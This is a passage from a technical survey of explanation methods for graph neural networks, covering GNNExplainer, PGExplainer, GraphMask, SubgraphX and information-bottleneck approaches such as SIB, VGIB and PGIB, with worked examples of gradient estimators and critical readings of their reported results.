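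Practitioners' complaints about GNNExplainer largely follow from its design. In *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, a student dissertation, Hieu (2023) applied it to synthetic payment data and found that the scores do not show whether an edge counts as evidence for or against fraud. Hieu therefore added Shapley values, which can be negative. A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when one piece of the input is added to every possible combination of the others. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, lists the arbitrary threshold and the lack of any check on biological plausibility as weaknesses. It also calls the need to retrain for every prediction prohibitive on the very large graphs used in the pharmaceutical industry. In the timings reported in *DEGREE*, one explanation took between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds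 on small test graphs, so a million explanations run one after another would take about five to nine days.

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) compared a range of explainers on nine real-world data sets. It measured how closely the network's output on the explanation matched its output on the full input, both for each node and for slightly altered copies of it. Edges picked at random did about as well as the leading methods, and sometimes better.

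## Choosing edges by gradient descent: PGExplainer, GraphMask and random edge sampling

PGExplainer and GraphMask are post-hoc explainers like GNNExplainer, but they sample edges at random during training instead of running the network on a single averaged graph. They repeatedly sample which edges to keep, run the network on the result, and adjust each edge's probability of being kept so that later samples preserve the prediction better. Making this adjustment by gradient descent requires computing how the outcome of a sample responds to a small change in the probability.

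### Why a keep-or-drop draw gives no gradient

Suppose that an edge has a score w and stays in the graph with probability σ(w), where σ is the sigmoid. At w = 1 this probability is 0.731. A program can make this draw (a Bernoulli draw, meaning one with two outcomes) by picking a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the edge if

log u − log(1 − u) + w > 0

With w = 1, the condition holds whenever u is above 0.269, which happens in 73.1% of draws. If u is 0.4, the left side is 0.595 and the edge stays. Raising w to 1.01 increases the left side to 0.605, but the edge still stays. The outcome is a step function of w, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes on the way from the loss back to w, so this zero makes the whole product zero, however much the edge matters.

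One way around this is the score-function estimator (REINFORCE), which never differentiates the draw. It multiplies the loss of each draw by the gradient of that draw's log-probability, so that edges that appear in low-loss draws become more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average, but a draw from a 30-edge graph yields only one loss for all 30 edges, so it takes many draws to work out which edges were responsible.

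### The binary concrete distribution

Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently proposed replacing the step with a sigmoid. The edge then gets a fractional weight:

e = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + w) / τ)

This is the binary concrete distribution, the two-outcome case of Gumbel-softmax. With many outcomes, the noise has a Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has the same distribution as log u − log(1 − u). The temperature τ sets how closely the sigmoid resembles a step. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on w, so the weight e has a derivative with respect to w, e(1 − e)/τ. GNNExplainer uses the same reparametrisation trick for its feature mask.

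For w = 1 and u = 0.4, dividing 0.595 by the temperature and applying the sigmoid gives a weight of 0.644 at τ = 1 and 0.997 at τ = 0.1. The table shows results over all values of u, with the loss set equal to the edge's weight for simplicity.

| | Weight at u = 0.4 | Slope at u = 0.4 | Average slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.644 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.08 |
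| τ = 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.026 | 0.196 | 0.54 |

The correct slope for a hard draw is 0.197, the rate at which σ(w) rises at w = 1. At τ = 1, the average slope is about a quarter too small, but it varies little between draws. At τ = 0.1, the average is almost right, but most draws give a slope near zero and the few close to the threshold give slopes of up to 2.5. Estimating the average as precisely as at τ = 1 would take more than 40 times as many draws. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick* states more generally that the gradient is unbiased for the relaxed objective but biased for the discrete one, and that lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias and raise the variance.

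The best temperature depends on the problem. Maddison and colleagues show that when τ is at most 1, the distribution of the weight has no peak strictly between 0 and 1. With such a peak, they warn, the model could learn to rely on a precise fractional value, which disappears when the draws become hard. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it during training. In simulations of interacting agents, *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found that a temperature of 0.5 gave a good balance.

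In its first tests, the relaxation gave lower losses than the score-function estimator. Jang and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to represent handwritten digits with 200 binary variables. The test loss was 105.0 nats with Gumbel-softmax and 112.2 with the score-function estimator. When the task was to predict the lower half of a digit from its upper half, the losses were 58.5 and 72.0, respectively.

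### Hard choices with soft gradients

With these relaxations, the network still runs on fractional edges. The straight-through estimator instead uses a hard 0 or 1 to compute the prediction and a substitute slope only for the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, in which the gradient passes through the threshold as if it were the identity function. The resulting gradient estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but this is not guaranteed with more layers. Jang and colleagues combined the hard choice with the slope of the Gumbel-softmax weight. On their autoencoder, this variant reached 111.5 nats, worse than the fully soft version.

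The true effect of an edge is the loss with it minus the loss without it. Straight-through is biased because it instead uses the slope of the loss at whichever edge weight was sampled, 0 or 1. Suppose the loss is the square of the edge's weight. The true difference is 1, but the slope is 2 with the edge and 0 without it, and at w = 1 the average slope is 1.46, almost half too much. ReinMax, a newer estimator, in effect averages the slopes at the two ends, which gives exactly 1 here, but its gradients have higher variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports a test in which their standard deviation was 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through. It also proposes two successors with lower variance, though both have more bias than ReinMax in practice. The tests used autoencoders, so they don't show which estimator is best for choosing edges.

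An advantage of straight-through for graphs is that the model needs a slope at 0 and 1 but need not be defined on fractional inputs (*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, 2020). Spinelli, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Stochastic Explainers and Subgraph Neural Networks can Increase Expressivity and Interpretability*, used it to give PGExplainer hard masks out of concern about "introduced evidence", which is information that a soft mask adds and the original graph did not contain.

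The hard concrete distribution is another way to get exact zeros. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, designed it for removing weights from a neural network during training. It takes a binary concrete draw, stretches it from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider one, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With w = 1, τ = 1/3 and this stretch, 14% of draws are exactly 0, 55% are exactly 1, and the remaining 31% lie between and still provide a gradient.

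The stretch also makes it possible to penalise the number of edges kept. With these limits, the probability that an edge's weight is not zero is

P(e ≠ 0) = σ(w − τ log(0.1/1.1)) ≈ σ(w + 2.4τ)

Summing this probability over the edges gives the expected number of edges kept, which has a gradient even though the count in any one draw does not. GNNExplainer penalises the sum of the mask values, so an edge with a weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas under a count it adds as much as an edge with a weight of 1. The stricter penalty makes sense because a network can still receive information through an edge with a very small weight.

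### PGExplainer: one scoring network for many graphs

Luo, Cheng and colleagues introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. PGExplainer treats the explanation subgraph as a random graph that includes each edge of G independently, so the probability of a subgraph is a product of one factor per edge. GNNExplainer's derivation makes the same assumption, but PGExplainer keeps the random draws, sampling each edge weight from the binary concrete distribution.

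The other change concerns where the scores come from. GNNExplainer learns a separate number for every edge of every graph. PGExplainer trains one small neural network that computes the score from the representations of the edge's two end nodes, taken from the last layer of the GNN under explanation:

w_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j])

Here z_i and z_j are the representations of nodes i and j, the semicolon joins them into one list, and MLP is a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units. To explain the prediction for a node v, the input also includes z_v, because an edge that matters for one node's prediction may not matter for another's. In the published setup each representation has 20 numbers, so the MLP used to explain graph labels has about 2,700 weights, regardless of graph size.

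Training repeats four steps over a collection of graphs while the GNN itself stays fixed:

1. Score every edge with the current network.
2. Draw one or more fractional subgraphs from those scores.
3. Run the GNN on the draws and compute the cross-entropy between its class probabilities there and on the full graph.
4. Adjust the scoring network to lower the cross-entropy plus penalties on size and on indecisive edge values.

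Explaining a new graph takes one pass through the GNN and one score per edge, with no optimisation. Luo and colleagues report that this makes PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train the scoring network. They also report interpretation AUCs up to 13.0% higher, in relative terms, for node labels and up to 24.7% higher for graph labels. As they increased the number of training examples from 1 to 30, the AUC rose and varied less, and a handful of examples was often enough for good results.

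Because PGExplainer uses the same network to score every edge, two edges whose end nodes have the same representations must receive the same score. This is appropriate in nitroethane, where the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are interchangeable. But if a molecule has two nitro groups with identical surroundings and either would be enough for the label, PGExplainer has to score both high or both low, so it cannot select just one.

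Luo and colleagues lower the temperature τ from 5 to 2 during training and remark that relatively high values work well, because more discrete graphs can hinder the optimisation. At τ = 2, an edge with w = 1 has a weight between 0.27 and 0.88 in 90% of draws. Descriptions of PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete are therefore wrong for much of training, though the weights approach 0 or 1 if the scores become large in magnitude. For the final explanation, PGExplainer keeps only the highest-scoring edges, so the user sees a hard subgraph that may differ considerably from the graphs on which the scoring network was trained.

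### GraphMask: a mask for every layer

An edge can matter in one layer of a GNN and not in the next, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give each edge a single value for the whole network. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced GraphMask, which selects separately in each layer which edges' messages to keep. It was built for language processing, where the nodes may be words or names and the edges grammatical or other links between them.

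GraphMask also replaces a dropped message with something other than zero:

new message = z × message + (1 − z) × b

The gate z is 1 for a message that is kept and 0 for one that is removed, and b is a learned baseline vector shared by the whole layer. The baseline is meant to keep the sums inside the network close to those it was trained on. Suppose a node adds up messages from ten neighbours, each with a value of about 2, so the network was trained on sums near 20. Deleting eight messages leaves a sum of about 4, and the prediction may change simply because 4 is abnormally low. Replacing those eight messages with a baseline of 2 keeps the sum near 20 but removes whatever distinguished them. An edge that mattered only because it added to the total can then be dropped.

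A small network computes each gate from the message and its two end nodes, using only what the GNN has at that layer. The gates follow the hard concrete distribution, and training solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of kept messages, subject to D(full output, masked output) ≤ ε

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.03. They weight the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while D is above ε and shrinks when D is below it, so the trade-off between size and accuracy is not fixed.

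The restriction on what the gates can use guards against "hindsight bias", in which an optimiser that is given the prediction for a single example can find a tiny subgraph that happens to reproduce it. To demonstrate this bias, Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a one-layer GNN on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges to decide whether one given colour was more common than another. The trained network was always right, so it had to be counting both colours, and the correct explanation is all the edges in those two colours. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that were correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that were selected.

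| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient subset | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained over many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

If a graph has four black edges and two blue ones, keeping only one black edge preserves the answer "more black than blue". The methods with low recall found this shortcut. It shows how to get the same output with the fewest edges, but not what the network did with the graph. A shared gate network can't easily take the shortcut, because it gives similar gates to black edges that look alike. PGExplainer, which was not in this comparison, also shares its scoring network, but it takes its inputs from the GNN's last layer, so its scores can depend on information that GraphMask excludes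 by design.

On a three-layer question-answering model, GraphMask removed 73% of the messages, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the remaining messages lowered it to 55.2%. About half of the kept messages were in the bottom layer. GNNExplainer gave that layer only 4.3% of its total importance, yet removing the layer lowered accuracy by 26 points, compared with 7 for the top layer. The most common type of link, between names with no other connection, was useful only in the bottom layer. A single mask for the whole network could not have shown this. In a model that labels who did what to whom in a sentence, Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed 96% of the messages, and performance fell by about half a point.

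A GraphMask training step takes at most twice as long as one for the original model. GraphMask and PGExplainer both train on random draws, so their scores can differ between runs.

### Edges that matter only together

PGExplainer and GraphMask decide each edge separately once the scores are fixed. The scores can take an edge's surroundings into account, because a node's representation reflects its neighbourhood, but the draws are independent. They therefore cannot pick one of two nitro groups at random and always leave out the other. Suppose each group has two bonds and one intact group is enough for the prediction. Picking one whole group at random always preserves the prediction, but including each of the four bonds independently with probability 0.5 leaves at least one group intact in only 44% of draws.

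As in GNNExplainer's derivation, the best solution can still be a single subgraph, but gradient descent may not reach it. Take a house motif with six edges, and suppose that the model's prediction survives only if all six are present. Count a preserved prediction as worth 1 and charge 0.05 for each edge kept:

value = p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆ − 0.05 (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆)

Keeping the house scores 0.7, compared with 0 for keeping nothing. With every probability at 0.5, raising one of them helps only if the other five edges are present, which has a chance of 0.5⁵, or 0.031. This is less than the penalty of 0.05 per edge, so gradient descent lowers all six probabilities and removes the house, even with exact gradients. If the probabilities start at 0.88, the chance that the other five edges are present is 0.53, and all six edges stay. This may be why Schlichtkrull and colleagues found it essential to begin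 training with GraphMask's gates open.

Luo and colleagues propose a penalty that pushes edges sharing a node towards similar weights. It made explanations more connected in a noisy version of BA-Shapes, but they showed this only in pictures and left the penalty out of their main comparison. The penalty links neighbouring edges whether or not they jointly affect the prediction, and it doesn't help identify distant edges that do.

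### SubgraphX: searching whole subgraphs

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that the importance of a subgraph does not follow from the importance of its edges. Their method, SubgraphX, uses Monte Carlo tree search to find connected subgraphs and evaluates each as a whole, without giving edges fractional values.

The search starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece. At each step it considers up to 12 removals and chooses one by adding a bonus for rarely tried removals to each one's past score, so early attempts spread out and later ones concentrate on removals that have scored well. After 20 runs from the full graph, the highest-scoring small subgraph becomes the explanation.

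The score is a Shapley value that treats the whole candidate subgraph as one unit. SubgraphX draws a random set S of other nodes nearby and computes

(prediction with S and the candidate) − (prediction with S alone)

and averages this over 100 draws of S. Nodes left out keep their edges but have all their features set to zero. If two edges in the candidate matter only together, the difference includes their joint effect, which is exactly what separate edge scores can miss. It can also include effects that depend on the surrounding nodes. Only nodes within reach of the GNN's layers count as nearby, which saves a great deal of computation.

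Scoring one candidate still takes 200 runs of the GNN. Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. Fidelity here is how much the prediction falls when the explanation is removed from the graph, so higher is better.

| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, drawing S from the whole molecule | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
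| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, plus 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Evaluating every possible S instead of sampling took more than ten hours. The fidelity of SubgraphX is nearly three times that of the other two methods, but the measure favours it. A Shapley value is an average fall in the prediction when the candidate is missing, so the search maximises something very close to the test score. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction by itself, and removing a good one does not change the prediction if the graph contains a redundant copy.

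SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, so, like GNNExplainer's rule of keeping the largest piece, it rules out explanations in separate parts. Its fidelity and speed also depend on which nodes it considers removing first. Starting with the least connected nodes gave a fidelity of 0.66 and took 107 seconds per molecule, while starting with the most connected ones gave 0.61 and took 22 seconds. RG-Explainer, which *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, has another way to avoid treating edges as independent. It uses reinforcement learning to train three parts, which choose a starting point, build the subgraph step by step and decide when to stop.

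For a few predictions, a minute or so each is acceptable. On these timings, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer after 23 molecules, including its training. A million explanations, run one after another, would take PGExplainer less than six hours and SubgraphX about two and a half years.

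## The subgraph information bottleneck (SIB)

Unlike the post-hoc explainers, SIB trains an extractor and a predictor together. It has no size budget because its objective penalizes the information the subgraph keeps about the input graph. Yu and colleagues called the selected subgraph the IB-subgraph. The name SIB comes from a follow-up by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Recognizing Predictive Substructures with Subgraph Information Bottleneck*, and many comparisons still list the method under its original name, GIB (graph information bottleneck).

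### The objective and its prediction term

The problem starts as a constrained one, to maximise I(Y;G_S) while keeping I(G;G_S) below a limit. Moving the limit into the objective with a weight β gives

maximise I(Y;G_S) − β I(G;G_S)

Both quantities are averages over a training set of many graphs with their true labels, so SIB avoids GNNExplainer's problem of defining mutual information for a single graph. But neither quantity can be computed directly for graphs, so SIB replaces each with something a neural network can calculate.

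The prediction term I(Y;G_S) depends on the true probability of each label given the subgraph. The predictor supplies an estimate of it, q(Y|G_S), and

I(Y;G_S) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|G_S)]

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predictor's, which is never negative. H(Y) doesn't depend on the model, so raising the right-hand side means minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier. (For numerical labels, Yu and colleagues use the squared error.)

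In the invented data set of 100 molecules, a predictor that outputs the correct 80/20 probabilities from the nitro group gives a bound equal to the true value, 0.278 bits. An overconfident predictor that outputs 95% and 5% gives a bound of only 0.076 bits, although the subgraph contains the same information. Training can close this gap, and the true value is never below the bound.

### Estimating the compression term

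The compression term I(G;G_S) has to go down, so here an upper bound would be the useful kind. The standard one requires a reference distribution over subgraphs, chosen in advance, and Yu and colleagues saw no reasonable choice for graph structures. (GSAT later made one.) They turned to the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

I(G;G_S) = sup_f { E_own[f(G,G_S)] − log E_mixed[exp f(G,G_S)] }

Here f is any function that scores a graph and a subgraph together. E_own averages over graphs paired with their own subgraphs, and E_mixed over graphs paired with subgraphs from randomly chosen graphs. The supremum, sup, is the highest value that any choice of f can reach or approach. This value is high when subgraphs retain a lot of information about the graphs they came from, because some f can then separate own pairs from mixed ones. It is zero when every graph yields the same subgraph, since no f can then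 separate them.

Suppose that the subgraph reveals only whether a molecule has a nitro group, which half of the 100 molecules do. The true mutual information is then 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. Let f give a score a to a pair in which molecule and subgraph agree about the nitro group, and 0 to any other pair. All own pairs agree and half of the mixed pairs do, so the expression equals a − log(½eᵃ + ½):

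| Score a | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.645 |
| Very large | Approaches 0.693 |

In SIB, f is a neural network, the statistics network. It encodes the graph and the subgraph with a GNN, which shares its weights with the extractor, joins the two results and passes them through a small network that outputs the score. Training then has two levels, and each outer round goes as follows:

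1. The extractor selects a subgraph from every graph in the batch.
2. The statistics network returns to its initial weights and takes T steps of gradient ascent, to raise the estimate as far as it can.
3. With the statistics network held fixed, the extractor and the predictor take one step of gradient descent on the classification loss plus β times the estimate, plus a connectivity loss described below.

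After the last round, the extractor alone produces the explanation.

### Minimising a lower bound

For any f, the estimate is at most the true mutual information, so SIB minimises a lower bound. A low estimate can mean either that the subgraph holds little information about the graph or that f detects that information poorly, as in the row with a = 1, where the estimate is 0.380 and the true value is 0.693. Because the extractor's gradients pass through f, the extractor can reduce the loss without compressing the subgraphs, by changing them so that f detects less of the information they hold.

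The safeguard is to refit f before every outer step. How well this works depends on T, especially because the published algorithm starts f from scratch each time. A larger T slows training. A finite batch also adds sampling error in either direction.

Yu and colleagues checked the scheme on a toy problem. One variable was −1 or 1, the other was the same number plus Gaussian noise, and the method adjusted the noise to reduce their mutual information. With 20,000 samples and 150 inner steps per round, the estimate fell together with a direct calculation of the mutual information. This is reassuring about the algorithm but is little evidence that it works on graphs, since f had only two numbers to compare. The 2021 follow-up proves an error bound for the estimator. The choice of formula doesn't seem to matter much. On MUTAG, classification accuracy was 77.6% with Donsker–Varadhan and 75.8% and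 75.6% with estimators built on two other divergences.

### Soft node assignment

SIB selects nodes rather than edges, and does so deterministically. A GNN, a small network and a softmax produce a table S with one row per node and two columns, which give the probabilities that the node belongs to the subgraph and to the rest of the graph. The predictor receives the sum of all node representations, each weighted by the node's probability of belonging to the subgraph. Yu and colleagues expect these probabilities to settle near 0 or 1 during training.

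The weighted sum includes information from outside the subgraph, because the GNN has already run on the whole graph. In the simplified network for nitroethane, selecting the nitrogen and the two oxygens gives (3, 4, 4) + 2 × (1, 2, 3) = (5, 8, 10). The 5 is a count of carbons, but the selected subgraph contains none. Running the same network on the nitro group alone gives (0, 7, 10). So a SIB predictor can depend on atoms that the explanation leaves out, which weakens the usual argument that a self-explainable model must be using its subgraph because the subgraph is its only input.

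### The connectivity loss

If the extractor starts with probabilities close to 0.5 everywhere, Yu and colleagues found, it tends to put all nodes on one side or to let redundant nodes leak into the subgraph's representation. They added a loss that favours decided assignments with few edges between the subgraph and the rest:

L_con = ‖Norm(SᵀAS) − I₂‖

A is the adjacency matrix, I₂ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, Norm divides each row by its sum, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a hard assignment, each diagonal entry of SᵀAS is twice the number of edges inside one side, and each off-diagonal entry is the number of edges between the two sides.

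On a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, putting nodes 1 and 2 in the subgraph leaves one edge inside each side and one edge between them. The rows of SᵀAS are (2, 1) and (1, 2), or (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) after normalising. All four entries differ from the identity by 1/3, so the loss is √(4/9) = 2/3. Other assignments cost more:

| Assignment | Normalised rows | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 1 and 2 in | (0.67, 0.33), (0.33, 0.67) | 0.67 |
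| Every node at 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Every node at 0.99 | (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.01) | 1.40 |
| Only node 1 in | (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8) | 1.44 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 in | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 |

At exactly 0.5, the connectivity loss has no slope because swapping "in" and "out" leaves it unchanged, so something else has to move the assignment away from 0.5. The loss also favors explanations with more than one atom. A single atom has no internal edge, so its row is always (0, 1) and the loss is at least 1.41. If one chlorine atom is the reason a molecule doesn't dissolve, the loss still penalizes selecting that atom alone. On one data set, the average subgraph size stayed between 47% and 50% of the molecule as the loss's weight varied between 1 and 10.

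### Results on molecular properties

The main test of explanations used ZINC, a collection of 250,000 molecules. Yu and colleagues selected molecules with a high value of one of four properties: QED, a 0-to-1 measure of how drug-like a molecule is; DRD2, the probability that it acts on a dopamine receptor; and estimated metabolic stability in human and in mouse liver, each on a base-10 logarithmic scale. They then treated the largest connected piece of each explanation as a molecule and compared its property with the original's. The baseline explanations were the top 50% or 70% of atoms as ranked by a network with attention. The table gives the average difference in the property, where lower is better, with the piece's share of the original molecule in brackets.

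| Method | QED | DRD2 | Human liver | Mouse liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 50% | 0.48 (23%) | 0.20 (35%) | 0.90 (24%) | 0.92 (30%) |
| Attention, top 70% | 0.41 (43%) | 0.16 (54%) | 1.18 (45%) | 1.69 (41%) |
| SIB | 0.38 (41%) | 0.06 (93%) | 0.37 (29%) | 0.72 (37%) |
| SIB, no connectivity loss | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| SIB, no compression term | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.20 |

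A method that returned the whole molecule would have a gap of zero, so a small gap means less when the subgraph is large. SIB's most striking result, a gap of 0.06 on DRD2, comes from subgraphs that keep nearly the whole molecule. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that SIB adapts to the task, since activity at the receptor depends on almost the whole molecule. They may be right, but then the explanation hardly singles out any part of the molecule. On QED, where the subgraph sizes are comparable, SIB's advantage is small, with a gap of 0.38 (standard deviation 0.12) against 0.41 (standard deviation 0.07).

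The human-liver result is the most convincing. SIB's subgraph is smaller than the 70% baseline's and not much larger than the 50% baseline's. Its gap of 0.37 corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the underlying quantity, compared with a factor of 8 for the better baseline.

This test doesn't match the objective, because a fragment can have high mutual information with the label without having the property itself. All the molecules in the QED set score at least 0.85, so the model learns what distinguishes very drug-like molecules from slightly less drug-like ones. The test measures how drug-like a fragment is by itself, and a gap of 0.38 means that a typical fragment has a QED of only about 0.5.

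The ablations suggest that both extra terms help, but the reported results come from selected runs. Training was unstable without the connectivity loss, and the model was very likely to select the whole graph without the compression term, so Yu and colleagues tried several initialisations to obtain the ablation results.

SIB's explanations were also more compact than the baselines', with 1.57 separate pieces per molecule on QED, against 2.04 and 3.38. Yu and colleagues retrained the model five times on QED and compared the atoms each new run selected with those the original run selected. Of the atoms selected by either run, 77% to 85% were selected by both. Two random halves of a molecule would give about 33%.

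### Classification accuracy and denoising

Discarding part of the graph could easily have cost accuracy. It didn't. With four GNN architectures on four data sets, adding SIB raised the average accuracy in all 16 combinations. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Data set and network | Without SIB | With SIB |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 74.3 ± 11.0 | 77.6 ± 7.5 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.5 ± 6.8 | 83.9 ± 6.4 |
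| PROTEINS, GIN | 70.7 ± 5.6 | 74.9 ± 5.1 |
| DD, GAT | 69.5 ± 4.5 | 76.9 ± 4.0 |

Most of the gains are smaller than the spread across test folds. The spread on MUTAG is as wide as one would expect from the older set of 188 molecules, where each fold has about 19 molecules and a single mistake lowers its accuracy by about five percentage points. All 16 comparisons showed gains, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but they come from only four data sets, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. An existing pooling method, SortPool, reached 84.4% on MUTAG, slightly above SIB's best.

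In the denoising experiment, Yu and colleagues added 30% redundant edges to each MUTAG graph and tested whether the selected edges were original. SIB selects nodes, so they converted each graph to its line graph, in which every edge becomes a node. SIB found 49.3% of the original edges, and 69.2% of the edges it selected were original. The corresponding figures for the better attention baseline were 32.4% and 67.5%. SIB's classification accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 66.7% for that baseline and 61.7% for a plain GCN.

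The precision figure doesn't support the paper's claim that SIB recovers the true structure. If a graph with 100 edges gains 30 more, 77% of its edges are real, so picking edges at random would give a precision of 77%. If "30%" instead means that added edges make up 30% of the finished graph, random picking gives 70%. SIB's precision is below both. The information bottleneck principle doesn't require keeping real edges that are irrelevant to the label, so the low precision isn't a failure of the principle. It does mean the small gain in accuracy came from something other than telling real edges from added ones.

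### Why a deterministic selection penalises variety

Miao and colleagues raise the main theoretical objection. Mutual information can be written as

I(G;G_S) = H(G_S) − H(G_S|G)

SIB always selects the same subgraph from a given graph, so H(G_S|G) is zero and the compression term reduces to H(G_S), the entropy of the selected subgraphs across the data set. One argument is that this tends to favour small subgraphs, because there are fewer possible small graphs and so their maximum entropy is lower. For example, with three kinds of atom and one kind of bond, there are 3 possible subgraphs of one atom, 6 of two bonded atoms and 18 of three atoms in a row, which gives maximum entropies of 1.58, 2.58 and 4.17 bits.

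It is a tendency and not a rule, because H(G_S) measures how much the subgraphs vary from one graph to the next. A ten-atom ring system selected in every molecule would have zero entropy. What the term penalises is showing different things for different graphs, and this can damage an explanation in a specific way. Suppose that a quarter of all molecules are mutagenic because of an NO2 group, another quarter because of an NH2 group, and the harmless half contain no nitrogen. Compare two extractors that both select nothing in harmless molecules:

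| What the extractor shows in mutagenic molecules | I(Y;G_S) | H(G_S) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group, NO2 or NH2 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1 − 1.5β |
| The nitrogen atom only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |

For any positive β, the objective prefers the bare nitrogen. A chemist would want to know which group it was.

The soft weights complicate this further, because a node with a weight of 0.01 instead of 0 still contributes faintly to the weighted sum. As long as no two graphs produce exactly the same sum, the true mutual information is at its maximum, whatever the weights. The penalty then works only because the statistics network, which estimates the mutual information, can't detect very faint signals. In practice, SIB kept between 48% and 95% of the molecule on ZINC, before any restriction to the largest piece, so it did not collapse to tiny subgraphs.

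### VGIB: replacing nodes with noise

*Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2022), which shares two authors with the original SIB paper, addresses these problems. It reports that SIB's training was unstable and its results degenerated. The estimated mutual information was sometimes negative, which is impossible for true mutual information but can happen with a badly fitted lower bound.

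Their method, VGIB, drops the statistics network and limits information by adding noise. A GNN computes a representation h for each node, and a small network turns it into a probability p of keeping it:

z = λh + (1 − λ)ε, where λ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

The noise ε comes from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the graph's node representations, so that a replaced node looks typical of the graph. The binary concrete relaxation lets gradients pass through λ. The predictor uses the pooled z. Noise on an important node hurts the prediction, so the model learns to keep p high for that node. Nodes with p of at least 0.5 form the explanation.

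Because the noise is Gaussian, the compression term has an upper bound in closed form. For sum pooling and a representation of one number, with the constants included, it is the average of

½ log(m/A) + (A + B²)/(2m) − ½

where m is the number of nodes, A the number that noise has replaced (for hard draws), and B the sum of the kept nodes' deviations from the mean, in standard deviations. In a graph of 20 nodes, replacing everything costs 0. Keeping 10 nodes costs at least 0.10 nats, keeping 19 costs at least 1.02, and keeping all 20 costs infinitely much. The B² term has little to do with size: five kept nodes that all lie one standard deviation above the mean add 0.63 nats, whereas deviations that cancel add nothing.

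This corrects the direction of the bound, but the formula limits the information in the pooled vector, not in the noisy graph. Yu, Cao and He assume that pooling loses no information, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. If pooling does lose information, the noisy graph can contain more than the bound allows. The noise also doesn't stop information leaking from neighbouring nodes, because the GNN runs on the intact graph before the noise is added.

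The practical gain was mostly speed. Training on the QED set took 147 seconds, against 1,713 for SIB and about 142 for attention. The property gaps improved modestly:

| Property | SIB | VGIB |
|---|---|---|
| QED | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Human liver | 0.37 ± 0.30 | 0.34 ± 0.28 |
| Mouse liver | 0.72 ± 0.55 | 0.69 ± 0.58 |
| Rat liver | 1.15 ± 0.68 | 1.02 ± 0.64 |

Accuracy was also slightly higher than SIB's in most comparisons. The largest difference was on a set of Reddit threads, where accuracy with a GCN was 82%, compared with 77% for SIB.

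### PGIB: comparing subgraphs with prototypes

An explanation subgraph shows which part of the graph the model used, but not what the model compared it with. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and Park, 2023) combines VGIB's noise with prototypes, learned vectors that represent typical subgraphs of a class. The model, PGIB, starts with seven prototypes per class and measures how close the selected subgraph's representation is to each. To make a prototype visible, PGIB replaces it with the nearest subgraph in the training data, which it finds with Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does. It also merges prototypes that become nearly identical.

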